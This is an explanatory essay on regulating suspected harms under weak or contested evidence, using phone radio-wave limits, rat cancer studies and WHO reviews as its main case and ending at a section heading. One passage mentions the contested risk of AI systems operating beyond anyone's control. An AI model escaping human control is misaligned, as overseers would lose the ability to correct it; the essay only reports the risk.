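# Regulating AI harms when the evidence is weak, contested and politically charged

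## What makes evidence of harm weak, contested or politically charged?

Regulators often have to decide what to do about a suspected harm before scientists have established whether it exists. If they act too soon, they may burden a harmless product, and if they wait too long, people may be hurt. Governments faced this problem with tobacco, industrial chemicals and radio waves from mobile phones. They now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), especially *general-purpose AI*, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can write text, produce computer code and do many other tasks. Lawyers, statisticians and epidemiologists (who study the causes of disease in populations) have argued over such cases for decades, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

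### Weak, contested and charged

People who oppose a rule often call the evidence for it "uncertain", a word that covers several different problems. Evidence is *weak* when the studies are few, small or indirect. It is *contested* when competent experts read the same studies differently. A question is *politically charged* when people's positions on it follow their party, income or identity.

Evidence of harm can be weak without being contested or politically charged. One example is the evidence on whether years of chatbot use affect people's ability to form their own judgements. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found little research that follows the same users over time. Experts therefore have few studies to dispute, and neither answer obviously favours one political party.

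Statistics on jobs and wages are plentiful, but economists disagree about how AI will affect employment and pay. Some expect new kinds of work to make up for lost jobs, while others expect automation to reduce both employment and pay. Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment at the time, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists of any political party could interpret these early figures as supporting either view.

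A question can be politically charged even when the evidence is strong, as it is for vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, called on a journal to retract a paper that found no link between aluminium in vaccines and disease. The journal refused, according to Scientific American's *Science and the Trump Presidency*. IFLScience's *Now RFK Jr Wants To Launch An Investigation Into Cellphone Radiation* contrasts vaccines with radio waves, another of Kennedy's concerns, where the results are less conclusive. The same politician can therefore make both questions politically charged, although the evidence on one is much stronger.

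Weak, contested and politically charged evidence call for different remedies. More research can strengthen weak evidence. Contested evidence may need a joint review under agreed rules, or an experiment whose result both sides agree in advance to accept. These remedies do little when the question is politically charged, because people who did not base their position on studies have little reason to change it when new ones appear.

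### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, and the *risk* is how likely and how large the harm is at the exposure people actually get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), bases its whole procedure on this difference. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), a volume on two industrial chemicals, opens with a statement of method that defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. IARC lists hazards even where the risk looks low, partly because nobody has measured many populations' exposure. In 2019 it replaced "risks" with "hazards" in the title of the series to reflect this approach.

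In 2011, IARC described radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", as Mogensen recalls in Scientific American. Readers of the news often miss that this is a judgement about a hazard and doesn't measure a phone user's chance of getting cancer.

The distinction between hazard and risk applies fairly easily to AI. A chatbot that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people would try, how much the explanation would help them, and whether they could get the materials and laboratory skills. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how much these barriers still hold people back. Officials may therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether to restrict it.

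### Two errors and the burden of proof

A regulator who must decide early may mistakenly restrict something harmless (a *false alarm*) or fail to restrict something harmful (a *missed harm*). Which error she makes more often depends on her *evidentiary threshold*, the strength of evidence she requires before she acts.

Suppose that 100 new products are suspected of causing harm and that 10 of them do. A regulator who acts on suggestive evidence might restrict 8 of the 10 harmful products, along with 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If she requires stronger proof, she might restrict only 2 harmless products but catch only 5 harmful ones. The higher threshold means 7 fewer harmless products restricted and 3 more harmful ones missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is, which can't be determined by counting errors. Only better studies can reduce both kinds of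 error at once.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry mostly about missed harms. They argue that too high a threshold for evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for evidence to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to consider the motives of those who call for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a high threshold is wrong in any given case, since people remember these examples because the harms turned out to be real.

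The *burden of proof* determines who must produce enough evidence to meet the threshold, and who loses if that evidence is lacking. When the evidence is weak, whoever carries the burden will fail to meet it, so the choice of who carries it can decide the outcome. That choice hardly matters when the evidence is strong.

Nobody could meet a requirement to prove that a product is perfectly safe. Under the criteria in GreenFacts' *IARC degrees of evidence*, even the most reassuring verdict, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", leaves open the possibility of a very small risk at the exposures studied. The criteria separate this verdict from "inadequate evidence", though companies and campaigners both have reason to blur the distinction. Evidence is inadequate when the studies are too poor, too small or too inconsistent to support a conclusion either way.

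Regulators do not always settle who bears the burden of proof, even for an old rule. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), which concerned 25-year-old US limits on radio-wave exposure, the challengers asked whether people who want stricter limits must prove the existing ones inadequate or the regulator must prove them adequate. The D.C. Circuit declined to answer because nobody had properly raised the question with the regulator first.

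### What each kind of evidence can show

Medical researchers rank study designs by how prone they are to bias. A Canadian task force introduced the idea in 1979, according to *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias*. A common ranking, from weakest to strongest, is anecdotes, laboratory and animal tests, observational studies, randomised trials and systematic reviews.

An *anecdote* is one person's account of what happened to them. Doctors write up the better documented ones as case reports. Anecdotes can give the first warning of a harm. IARC notes that many early discoveries of workplace cancers began when workers and their doctors saw too many cases in one trade. In rare instances, a series of cases can be compelling by itself if the exposure is unusual and the risk is high, as with plants that contain aristolochic acid. But anecdotes lack a comparison. They don't show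 how many people had the same exposure and stayed well, so they can seldom distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

In a *laboratory or animal test*, the researcher controls the dose. Such tests can show that an agent damages cells or causes tumours in rats, and sometimes how, but not that people suffer the same harm at everyday exposures. John Bucher, the senior scientist on the US government's rodent studies of phone radiation, acknowledged this limit in his own work. In remarks quoted by Fox News, he said that people absorb the radiation mostly in the tissue nearest the phone, and that the animals received more of it, for longer, than people do.

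Opinions differ on where these tests belong in the ranking. The five-level scale in *Characteristics of Medical Research News Reported on Front Pages of Newspapers* puts them at the bottom, with expert opinion. IARC treats animal experiments and research on mechanisms as separate streams of evidence and weighs them together with human studies. The difference makes sense because the two systems serve different purposes. A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know what it does to patients, while an agency looking for hazards wants a warning before anyone gets sick. Testing an AI model before its release resembles laboratory work and has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's test results and its usefulness or danger in the world.

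*Observational studies* compare people as they live, without assigning anyone an exposure. In a cohort study, researchers follow exposed and unexposed people and record who falls ill. In a case-control study, they start with ill and healthy people and compare their past exposure. Ecological studies compare whole populations, for instance brain cancer rates before and after phones became common. According to IARC, cohort and case-control studies supply most of the human evidence it evaluates. These studies can reveal an association between exposure and disease at real-life doses and estimate its size. They are prone to *confounding*, in which a third factor, such as smoking, accounts for the association. Chance can also distort results, particularly in small studies, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values around their estimate that chance alone could easily produce.

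A *randomised trial* deals with confounding by assigning the exposure by chance, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* calls trials the gold standard for judging treatments. Trials of suspected harms are scarce because it is unethical to expose people to something probably harmful to study its effects. Trials also tend to be short, so they may show whether a text written by AI changes readers' opinions, but are unlikely to show what a decade of such texts does to them.

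A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a question and grades them by rules fixed in advance. This makes it harder to cite only convenient results, and combining studies can reveal effects too small for any single study to detect. But if the studies are biased, combining twenty of them may give a precise wrong answer. In September 2026, the US health department asked for evidence about radio waves and invited personal stories from people who believe that their devices harmed them. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer, told Pappas in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that a health agency would normally review all the evidence, with its strengths and weaknesses, and that collecting opinions is a very different process.

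The ranking is only a rough guide because it is based on study design alone, so a careless trial ranks above a careful cohort study. Experts can also still disagree about what a study shows. In the D.C. Circuit case, the challengers took two rodent studies from 2018 as sufficient evidence that radio waves cause cancer in animals, while an international commission on radiation protection concluded that the studies provided no such evidence.

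### Who decides what

Standard-setting bodies, agencies and courts do different jobs. A standard-setting body is usually a committee of engineers and scientists that writes a technical limit or a test method, which has no legal force until a government adopts it. An agency decides whether to make a binding rule and how strict to make it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephone services in the United States, based its exposure limits on the standards of three such bodies. IARC leaves regulation to governments. A court that reviews an agency's decision asks whether the agency followed the law and explained itself. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had given no reasoned explanation for keeping its limits despite evidence about harms other than cancer, and ordered it to provide one. The judges took "no position in the scientific debate". This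 division of labour can leave a decision without an explanation. The FCC had relied on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FDA had stated its conclusion without giving reasons, and the judges could not supply reasons for either.

### The evidence dilemma

General-purpose AI systems gain abilities quickly, while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that cause harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

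The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already used the term "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes its fuller wording, which says that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly. The first edition applied the dilemma to loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. It described the probability of this as "particularly contested" and warned that if preparations were put off until the danger was clear, there might not be enough time left to complete them.

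The dilemma arises partly because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and its abilities may improve within months while a major law takes years. Companies also keep private much of what they know about their training data and internal test results. When a company already has the missing evidence, a government can shorten the wait by asking for it. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

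### Why radio waves are the main comparison

The regulation of radio waves from phones and masts is the closest thing to a long experiment in regulating when evidence is weak, contested and politically charged. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) describes research going back decades. *Recent Research on electromagnetic fields and Health Risk* (Huss, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026) is the twentieth report in a series for Sweden's radiation authority. The WHO has commissioned 12 systematic reviews. So a lack of time for research cannot explain why the argument continues.

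The American limit dates from 1996 and guards against the heating of body tissue. The dispute is largely about whether weaker exposure does harm in some other way, and a good deal of money depends on the answer. The FCC auctions airwaves to mobile carriers and wants them to build faster. It had not issued updated guidelines by January 2026, more than four years after the court's ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026).

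The politics are just as current, with two arms of the US government moving in opposite directions on wireless technology. Kennedy, who is listed among the lawyers on the challengers' brief in the 2021 case, now runs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 17 September 2026, HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields. Thirteen days later, the FCC cut back environmental reviews so that companies could build wireless networks sooner, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*.

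The comparison is limited because engineers can measure radio waves with a meter and their physics doesn't change, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months. Radio researchers did face a milder version of this problem. The FCC set aside the US rodent study partly because the animals had been exposed to radiation from 2G and 3G phones, at a time when carriers were starting to build 5G.

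## How were limits on radio-wave exposure set, and do they hold up?

The limits on radio waves in most countries are based on a few experiments on hungry rats and monkeys. In the early 1980s, US Navy researchers had the animals press a lever for food pellets and exposed them to radio waves for 40 to 60 minutes at a time. Above a certain dose, the animals pressed the lever less often. Committees took this change in behaviour as the first sign of harm and calculated the limits from that dose.

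### From 4 watts per kilogram to a phone limit

Researchers express the dose as the *specific absorption rate* (SAR), the radio-wave power that each kilogram of body tissue absorbs, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). *Scientific evidence invalidates health assumptions underlying the FCC and ICNIRP exposure limit* (Belyaev, Blackman and colleagues, 2022) argues against the limits and describes the original results. The monkeys slowed down at doses between 3.2 and 8.4 W/kg, and the rats between 3.8 and 4.9 W/kg. In another experiment, four hours at 4 W/kg warmed monkeys by 0.7 °C. Standard-setters chose 4 W/kg, averaged over the whole body, as the dose at which harm begins, and attributed the harm to overheating.

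They divided this figure by 10 to get the limit for workers, 0.4 W/kg. They divided by a further 5 to get the limit for the public, 0.08 W/kg, which is one fiftieth of the threshold. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose guidelines are the basis of the law in most countries, explains the difference in *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020). Workers have training and can take precautions, whereas the public includes children and sick people who may not know about their exposure.

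A phone held to the ear heats a small part of the head but hardly affects the whole-body average, so phones need a separate limit. The committees estimated that when radio waves reach the whole body, the most exposed parts absorb 10 to 20 times the average. They therefore allowed any one part to absorb 20 times the whole-body limit for the public, or 1.6 W/kg. The United States applies this figure to any single gram of tissue, while ICNIRP allows 2 W/kg averaged over 10 grams.

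The amount of tissue over which absorption is averaged matters more than the gap between the limits of 1.6 and 2 W/kg. If one gram of tissue absorbs 5 W/kg and the nine grams around it absorb 1 W/kg, the phone fails the American test, which averages over one gram, but passes the international one, because the average over all ten grams is 1.4 W/kg. Both sets of rules allow higher doses in the hands, feet and outer ear.

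### The heating premise

All these figures rest on the premise that radio waves from phones and masts do harm only by heating. This premise has a basis in physics, because radio waves carry too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms and so cannot damage DNA in the way X-rays do.

Bailey, Foster and Chou (2026) object to this description in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave*. They helped to develop the rival standard of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and two of them work in consulting. On their account, the committees considered every reported effect, whatever its cause, and found no convincing evidence of any below the heating threshold. A limit that prevents heating would then also prevent any effect that needs a higher dose. If they are right, the premise is a finding that a good experiment could overturn.

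ICNIRP counts a harmful effect as "substantiated" if other researchers have confirmed it, the studies are good enough, and the result fits current scientific understanding. It may relax these conditions when there is other good reason to expect harm, such as a known mechanism. This is a high standard of evidence, and it is hardest to meet for an effect that nobody can explain.

According to ICNIRP, the safety factor of 50 allows for differences between people, air temperature, clothing, errors in estimating the dose, and uncertainty in the health research. But the whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg is still based on the dose that causes heating. If radio waves also caused cancer by some other route, the harmful dose could be far below that limit, or there might be no safe dose. The limit also applies to an average over 30 minutes. This suits heat, because the body sheds it, but it means the limit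 is the same for ten years of exposure as for one afternoon.

When the FDA asked for animal tests of phone radiation in 1999, it wrote that the exposure guidelines "may not be protective against any non-thermal effects of chronic exposures" (quoted in *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*).

### The 2011 classification and the studies of people

The first official warning about cancer came from studies of people. In 2011, an IARC committee met for eight days in Lyon and classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B), which ranks below "probably carcinogenic" and "carcinogenic". Lin (2025), the critic whom Bailey and colleagues were answering, traces the decision to higher rates of two tumours among heavy or long-term phone users: glioma, a cancer of the brain's supporting cells, and acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve between ear and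 brain. The committee had little evidence from animals.

The largest of the case-control studies was Interphone, in which researchers in 13 countries compared 5,190 people who had brain tumours with 7,658 who did not. Elwood and Karipidis summarise the result as no overall increase in risk, with a small increase among those who had spent the most hours on calls. That increase could be a real effect of heavy use, or it could come from errors of memory, since people with a brain tumour may search their past for a cause and overestimate how much they phoned.

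Cohort studies largely avoid this problem, because researchers ask about phone use before anyone falls ill. The two biggest, the Million Women Study in Britain and the international COSMOS study, have not shown an increased risk. MOBI-Kids, a case-control study of 899 young people with brain tumours and 1,910 without, in 14 countries, did not show one either. A Swedish group has reported higher risks, and some researchers argue that the evidence now justifies IARC's top category, as *Swedish Public Railway Transportation Environments May Be Associated With High Exposure* recounts.

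Cancer registry data don't depend on people's memories. In New Zealand, glioma became slightly less common between 1995 and 2020, while phone use became almost universal. Elwood and Karipidis, who both worked on the WHO's review of human cancer studies, conclude that this trend reasonably excludes a 15% rise in risk across all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. The trend equally excludes a risk 2.5 times as high among the heaviest-using tenth, since an extra 150% in a tenth of the population adds 15% overall. A doubled risk in the top twentieth would add only 5%, which might not be detectable in the registry data.

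### The rat studies of 2018

The animal tests that the FDA had requested took almost two decades and cost about $30 million. The National Toxicology Program (NTP), the US government's programme for testing whether substances are poisonous or cause cancer, published the results in *Toxicology and carcinogenesis studies in Sprague Dawley (Hsd:Sprague Dawley SD) rats* (2018). Its researchers exposed groups of 90 male rats to the kind of signals that 2G and 3G phones used, for about 18 hours a day over two years, switching the signal on and off every ten minutes. The whole-body doses were 1.5, 3 and 6 W/kg, or roughly 19, 38 and 75 times the public limit.

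More of the exposed male rats developed malignant schwannomas of the heart, a rare tumour of the cells that wrap nerves. The NTP called this "clear evidence" of carcinogenic activity, its strongest rating. It found "some evidence" for gliomas and for tumours of the adrenal gland. The results in female rats and mice were equivocal, according to Smith-Roe, Wyde and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the genotoxicity of cell phone radiofrequency radiation*.

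The exposed rats lived longer than the unexposed ones, which makes the tumour results harder to interpret. Only 28% of the unexposed males survived to the end of the study. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* gives survival rates of 50%, 55% and 68% for the low, middle and high doses. Heart schwannomas and gliomas both tend to appear late in a rat's life, so animals that live longer have more time to develop them. Statisticians can adjust for this, but the adjustment is rough when there are only a few tumours.

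The unexposed male rats in the NTP study had no heart schwannomas or gliomas. In earlier NTP studies, about 1.3% of unexposed males had heart schwannomas and 2% had gliomas. At the earlier rate, a group of 90 would have no heart schwannomas about three times in ten, so the zero is not suspicious, but it makes any increase among the exposed rats look larger. According to *Are Exposures to Multiple Frequencies the Key to Future Radiofrequency Research?*, one of the NTP's own reviewers said of an early partial report that the result would not have been statistically significant if the controls had developed tumours at the historical rate.

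The third objection concerns heat. The NTP's pilot study indicated that the rats warmed by less than 1 °C. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, argues in *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) that the researchers probably underestimated the warming, because they took temperatures under the skin and only after the exposure ended. Belyaev and colleagues reply that a month of exposure at the same doses damaged no tissue, and that nobody has shown that such slight warming causes tumours.

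How much the NTP result bears on the limits depends on this argument. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) points out in *Spotlight on “The international collaborative animal study”* (2026) that when each dose was compared with the controls, the increases in heart and brain tumours were statistically significant only at 6 W/kg. That dose is above the 4 W/kg at which standard-setters assume harm. If heat caused the tumours, the limits would still have a safety margin, though the harm they guard against would be more serious than a disruption in rats' lever-pressing.

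A second study is harder to reconcile with the limits. Researchers at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy exposed rats for 19 hours a day to a much weaker signal, meant to resemble a phone mast's. Belyaev and colleagues report a significant increase in heart schwannomas among males at 0.1 W/kg, barely above the public limit of 0.08 W/kg and far too weak to overheat a rat. ICNIRP rejected both studies, but Belyaev and colleagues see the same rare tumour in two laboratories as confirmation.

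### The reviews commissioned by the WHO

In 2019 the WHO commissioned systematic reviews of the whole field to prepare for its assessment of the risks. The Swiss expert group BERENIS (2025) counts twelve reviews. The reviewers graded their confidence in each result as high, moderate, low or very low. The grading system comes from medicine and reserves "high" for experiments, so even an excellent set of cohort studies can reach only "moderate".

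The review of cancer in people reached that ceiling. It covered 63 studies and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, or between broadcasting masts and childhood leukaemia. Experiments on volunteers gave moderate to high confidence that exposure doesn't cause symptoms such as headaches. On many other questions, confidence was low or very low. In animals, reviewers found two unfavourable effects with moderate confidence: fewer pregnancies after males were exposed, and lower foetal weight after females were exposed.

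How reviewers select studies can decide what they find. Belyaev and colleagues cite a count in which 93 of 100 experiments found *oxidative stress*, a chemical imbalance that can damage cells. The WHO's reviewers started with 11,599 studies on that subject and kept only 56, according to Microwave News' *News & Comment*. They found no effect, with very low confidence. There is good reason to be strict, because *Physiological and health-related effects of 5G-relevant radiofrequency fields* found that poorly designed studies were more likely to report an effect. Its reviewers judged 57 of their 107 studies too prone to bias to use.

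In one of the twelve reviews, by contrast, Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern and her colleagues examined studies of cancer in animals and reported high certainty that radio waves increase gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats, and moderate certainty for several other cancers. The high rating applies to the animals, and the reviewers described extrapolation to people as "particularly complex".

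Mevissen's team had planned to combine the studies statistically, but decided that they differed too much and relied mainly on the NTP and Ramazzini results. Four scientists at BfS, led by Belenki, then combined the studies themselves. According to ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), Belenki's team found that the odds of glioma were 3.3 times as high in exposed animals (confidence interval 0.46 to 23.84) and the odds of heart schwannoma were 9.11 times as high (1.51 to 54.84). Because the intervals were so wide, the team lowered the certainty rating from high to low.

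The glioma interval includes 1 (no effect), but the schwannoma interval does not, so the critics' own analysis still shows an increase in heart tumours, though its size is very uncertain. "High certainty" was too strong, but ARPANSA goes too far the other way when it uses these figures as part of a case against any link.

Mevissen's team admitted many of the smaller errors that Belenki and colleagues had found. But they maintained that results from different strains of rat shouldn't be combined in one calculation, and that for rare cancers a positive study should count even if another is negative. A small study can easily miss a rare tumour, but reviewers who ignore negative studies can never conclude that an exposure is safe.

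Both camps have been stricter with the reviews they dislike. Melnick and colleagues concluded in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* that the set of reviews provides "no assurance of safety", but they praised Mevissen's review. The regulator ARPANSA defended the others in *WHO systematic reviews find no association between RF EMF and health outcomes* and called Mevissen's flawed. ARPANSA was right on one point. Melnick's group had complained that the human cancer review only compared people who had used a phone with people who never had, but the review also analysed years of use, hours of calls and number of calls.

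### The Japanese and Korean repeats

In 2019, teams in Japan and Korea began a smaller, independent repeat of the disputed NTP study, and they published in January 2026. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the Japanese half. The researchers divided male rats of the strain used by the NTP into three groups of 70. One group was exposed to one of the NTP's two signals at 4 W/kg for 18 hours and 20 minutes a day over two years. A *sham-exposed* group lived in the same kind of chamber with no signal, and a third group lived in ordinary cages. The researchers chose 4 W/kg because the NTP's top dose had warmed the animals enough that heat might have affected the tumours.

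Neither team found a significant increase in any tumour of the heart, brain or adrenal glands, or any damage to DNA. BfS set their counts side by side:

| | Heart schwannomas, exposed | Heart schwannomas, sham | Gliomas, exposed | Gliomas, sham | Survival, exposed | Survival, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 of 68 | 1 of 70 | 1 of 68 | 0 of 70 | 64.7% | 42.9% |
| Korea | 2 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 58.6% | 54.3% |
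| Both | 3 of 138 | 1 of 140 | 2 of 138 | 1 of 140 | – | – |

Three heart tumours in exposed rats against one in unexposed rats is weak evidence that exposure causes tumours. If exposure made no difference, at least three of four tumours would occur in exposed rats about 31% of the time. But the experiment could hardly have detected a modest effect. With 70 rats in each group, even if the controls had no tumours, the exposed group would have needed six to pass the usual test of significance. That is more than 8% of the animals, while the tumour normally affects about 1%.

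Imaida and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out very small changes in rare tumours. They also mistakenly cite the absence of heart schwannomas among exposed rats as evidence against a link, although their own table shows one such tumour. ARPANSA concedes that groups of 70 may be too small for studying rare cancers, but its *Swiss Expert Group (BERENIS): WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks* wrongly states that the two studies "ruled out the risk of cancers". BfS, whose staff led the criticism of Mevissen's review, is more careful and concludes that the new results do not necessarily contradict the NTP's.

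Like the NTP's rats, the Japanese rats lived longer when exposed. BfS's explanation is that radio waves warmed the rats, so they needed less food to keep up their body temperature. They ate between 8% and more than 30% less, and rats on a restricted diet live longer. This makes the tumour counts harder to interpret, because a longer life gives tumours more time to appear, while eating less may suppress some of them.

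Critics objected to the study's design as well as its size. Testing guidelines for cancer call for at least three dose levels, according to *The Contribution of In Vivo Mammalian Studies*. With only one, nobody can check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, as the NTP had found. The Japanese team had also planned a group at 6 W/kg and quietly dropped it, according to *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026) in Microwave News, a newsletter long sympathetic to the critics. Ronald Melnick, who led the design of the NTP study, and two colleagues argued that these choices "systematically biased the study toward null results", according to Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026). That criticism fits the single dose and small groups better than the decision to avoid 6 W/kg, because a second positive result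 at that dose would not have settled the argument about whether heat was responsible.

### What a limit based on cancer would look like

Melnick has also calculated, with Moskowitz, what the limits would be if regulators treated radio waves like a cancer-causing chemical (*Exposure Limits to Radiofrequency EMF Do Not Account for Cancer Risk*, 2026). They used the animal data to estimate the dose at which an extra 1% of animals develop tumours. They then assumed that the extra risk is proportional to the dose, and divided that dose by 1,000 to get the dose at which the extra risk is 1 in 100,000.

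Melnick and Moskowitz conclude that the present public limit of 0.08 W/kg is 15 to 900 times too high. For one hour of exposure a day, they calculate a limit of about 0.0008 to 0.005 W/kg, and for longer daily exposure a lower one. From the animal studies of male fertility, they get a factor of 8 to 24. EHN's *Study* reports that the Ramazzini data imply exposure from masts should fall by a factor of 4,200. *Development of health-based exposure limits for radiofrequency radiation from wireless devices* (Uche and Naidenko, 2021), written for the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign organisation, had earlier applied a similar method to the NTP data.

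The result depends mostly on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose, so that no dose is safe. Melnick and Moskowitz assume this because nobody has established a mechanism that would imply a safe dose, and regulators commonly assume the same about chemicals that damage DNA. But if overheating caused the NTP's tumours, there would be a safe dose, and the straight line would be wrong by a wide margin. They also take the tumour increase as given, so every objection to the NTP study applies to their calculation too. The calculation is a reasonable estimate of how strict a limit should be if radio waves cause cancer at any dose, but it isn't evidence that they do.

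### Where the evidence stands

The limits protect well against overheating, and even their critics focus on other kinds of harm. Human studies make a large cancer risk from ordinary phone use unlikely, but they don't rule out a small risk or one confined to the heaviest users. A slight increase in heart tumours remains possible in male rats exposed to 50 to 75 times the public limit. The evidence of harm below the limits is weak. SCHEER, the EU's scientific committee, found no moderate or strong evidence of it in its *Final Opinion on the need of a revision of the annexes* (2023). The Ramazzini result is the most awkward exception, and the Japanese and Korean teams did not test a dose close to the one used in that study.

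That record gives regulators little reason to cut the limits by a factor of hundreds. They have more reason to explain why limits derived from an hour's exposure should protect people over a lifetime. A court found that the FCC (2020) had not adequately explained this when it closed its inquiry into the American limits.

The null results of 2026 have not ended the dispute, partly because the two sides disagree about what a failed replication means. ICNIRP does not count a finding as evidence if others cannot confirm it, while Mevissen's team argues that a positive finding on a rare cancer still counts after a negative one. The two sides can therefore agree on every number in the table above and still draw opposite conclusions.

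Some of the research that might narrow the gap has not happened. The Japanese and Korean teams had planned to pool their data, but neither paper gives a date. In 2019 the NTP announced experiments on how radio waves might cause tumours, then closed the programme without doing them. IARC's director had put off a new assessment to wait for the Asian results. The agency's advisers have since recommended that it be done, but no earlier than late 2027, according to Microwave News' *IARC Again Asked to Review RF Cancer Risk, Just Not Right Away* (2024).

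## How likely must a harm be before a rule is justified?

Regulators have to decide what to do about radio waves before IARC's next assessment, without knowing whether a few extra heart tumours in rats indicate a risk to people. They can still work out how likely the harm would have to be for a stricter limit to be worth its cost.

### The basic threshold

Suppose a harm has probability p of being real. A rule against it would cost C a year either way, and would prevent harm worth H a year if the harm is real. On average, the rule's net benefit is pH − C a year, so it is worth having when p is greater than C/H. If C is 1 and H is 5, there must be more than a 20% chance that the harm is real. If H is 100, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

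Of the 100 suspected products imagined earlier, a stricter evidentiary threshold spared 7 more harmless ones but missed 3 more harmful ones. On the same figures, each false alarm imposes a needless burden of 1 unit, while each missed harm is a net loss of 4, because 5 units of harm occur and the rule's burden of 1 is avoided. The stricter threshold therefore saves 7 units and loses 12. If the harm were only 3 units, each miss would lose 2, and the stricter threshold would be the better choice because it would save 7 and lose 6.

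Real values of H are rarely this precise. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) gives the example of a stricter US limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year. It might save as few as 5 lives a year or more than 100, so each life saved could cost about $40 million or about $2 million.

People also dislike large losses more than their expected value implies. Sunstein offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and running a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The threshold here is 20/1,980, slightly more than 1%, so the gamble has a slightly lower expected loss. Most people would still pay the $20, and they buy insurance for the same reason. A government that shared its voters' aversion to large losses would act at probabilities somewhat below C/H when the possible loss was ruinous.

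### When a study could settle the question

The formula assumes that the regulator decides once and for all, but usually she can also try to find out more. Keep C at 1 and H at 5, look ahead ten years, and suppose that a one-year study would settle whether the harm is real. Leaving aside what the study costs, her options have these average results:

| Policy | Harm has a 10% chance of being real | Harm has a 30% chance of being real |
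|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | −5 | 5 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, then a rule only if the harm is real | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Provisional rule during the study, kept only if the harm is real | 3.1 | 11.3 |

If the harm has a 10% chance of being real, a permanent rule has an expected loss of 0.5 a year, or 5 over ten years. If the regulator studies the question first, she gives up a year of protection but then imposes the rule only if the harm is real. In that case the rule is worth 4 in each of the nine remaining years, or 36 in total. A 10% chance of gaining 36 gives an expected gain of 3.6. Imposing a provisional rule during the study year reduces the expected gain by 0.5. If the harm has a 30% chance of being real, the provisional rule increases it by 0.5 instead.

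The study matters much more than the threshold. If the chance of harm is 30%, the study raises the best available result from 5 to 11.3, while having a rule during the study year changes the result by only 0.5. Two officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 30% should both order the study, which leaves them little to disagree about.

A provisional rule is better than waiting for the study only if the government is very likely to repeal the rule after a reassuring result. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% and the rule stays in force whatever the study finds. The expected net benefit is then 5, the same as for a permanent rule and less than half that of waiting. To do better than waiting, the provisional rule needs a chance of repeal above 92% after a reassuring study. The threshold is this high because the rule gains only 0.5 during the study, while an unnecessary rule left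 in force for nine more years loses 9.

Waiting carries the opposite danger, that the government won't act on what the study finds. If the rule has only a 40% chance of passing after the study confirms the harm, perhaps because the industry has grown too powerful, studying first yields 4.3, which is worse than adopting a rule at the start that nobody could ever repeal.

These lessons also assume that the study is quick. If it took eight of the ten years, it would add only 0.8 to the best result at 10% and 1.4 at 30%, while the choice of whether to have a rule in the meantime would make a difference of 4. The US government's rat study of phone radiation took almost two decades and didn't settle the question. For a hazard like that, the regulator can again decide almost entirely by comparing p with C/H.

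### Why 5 per cent is a different kind of number

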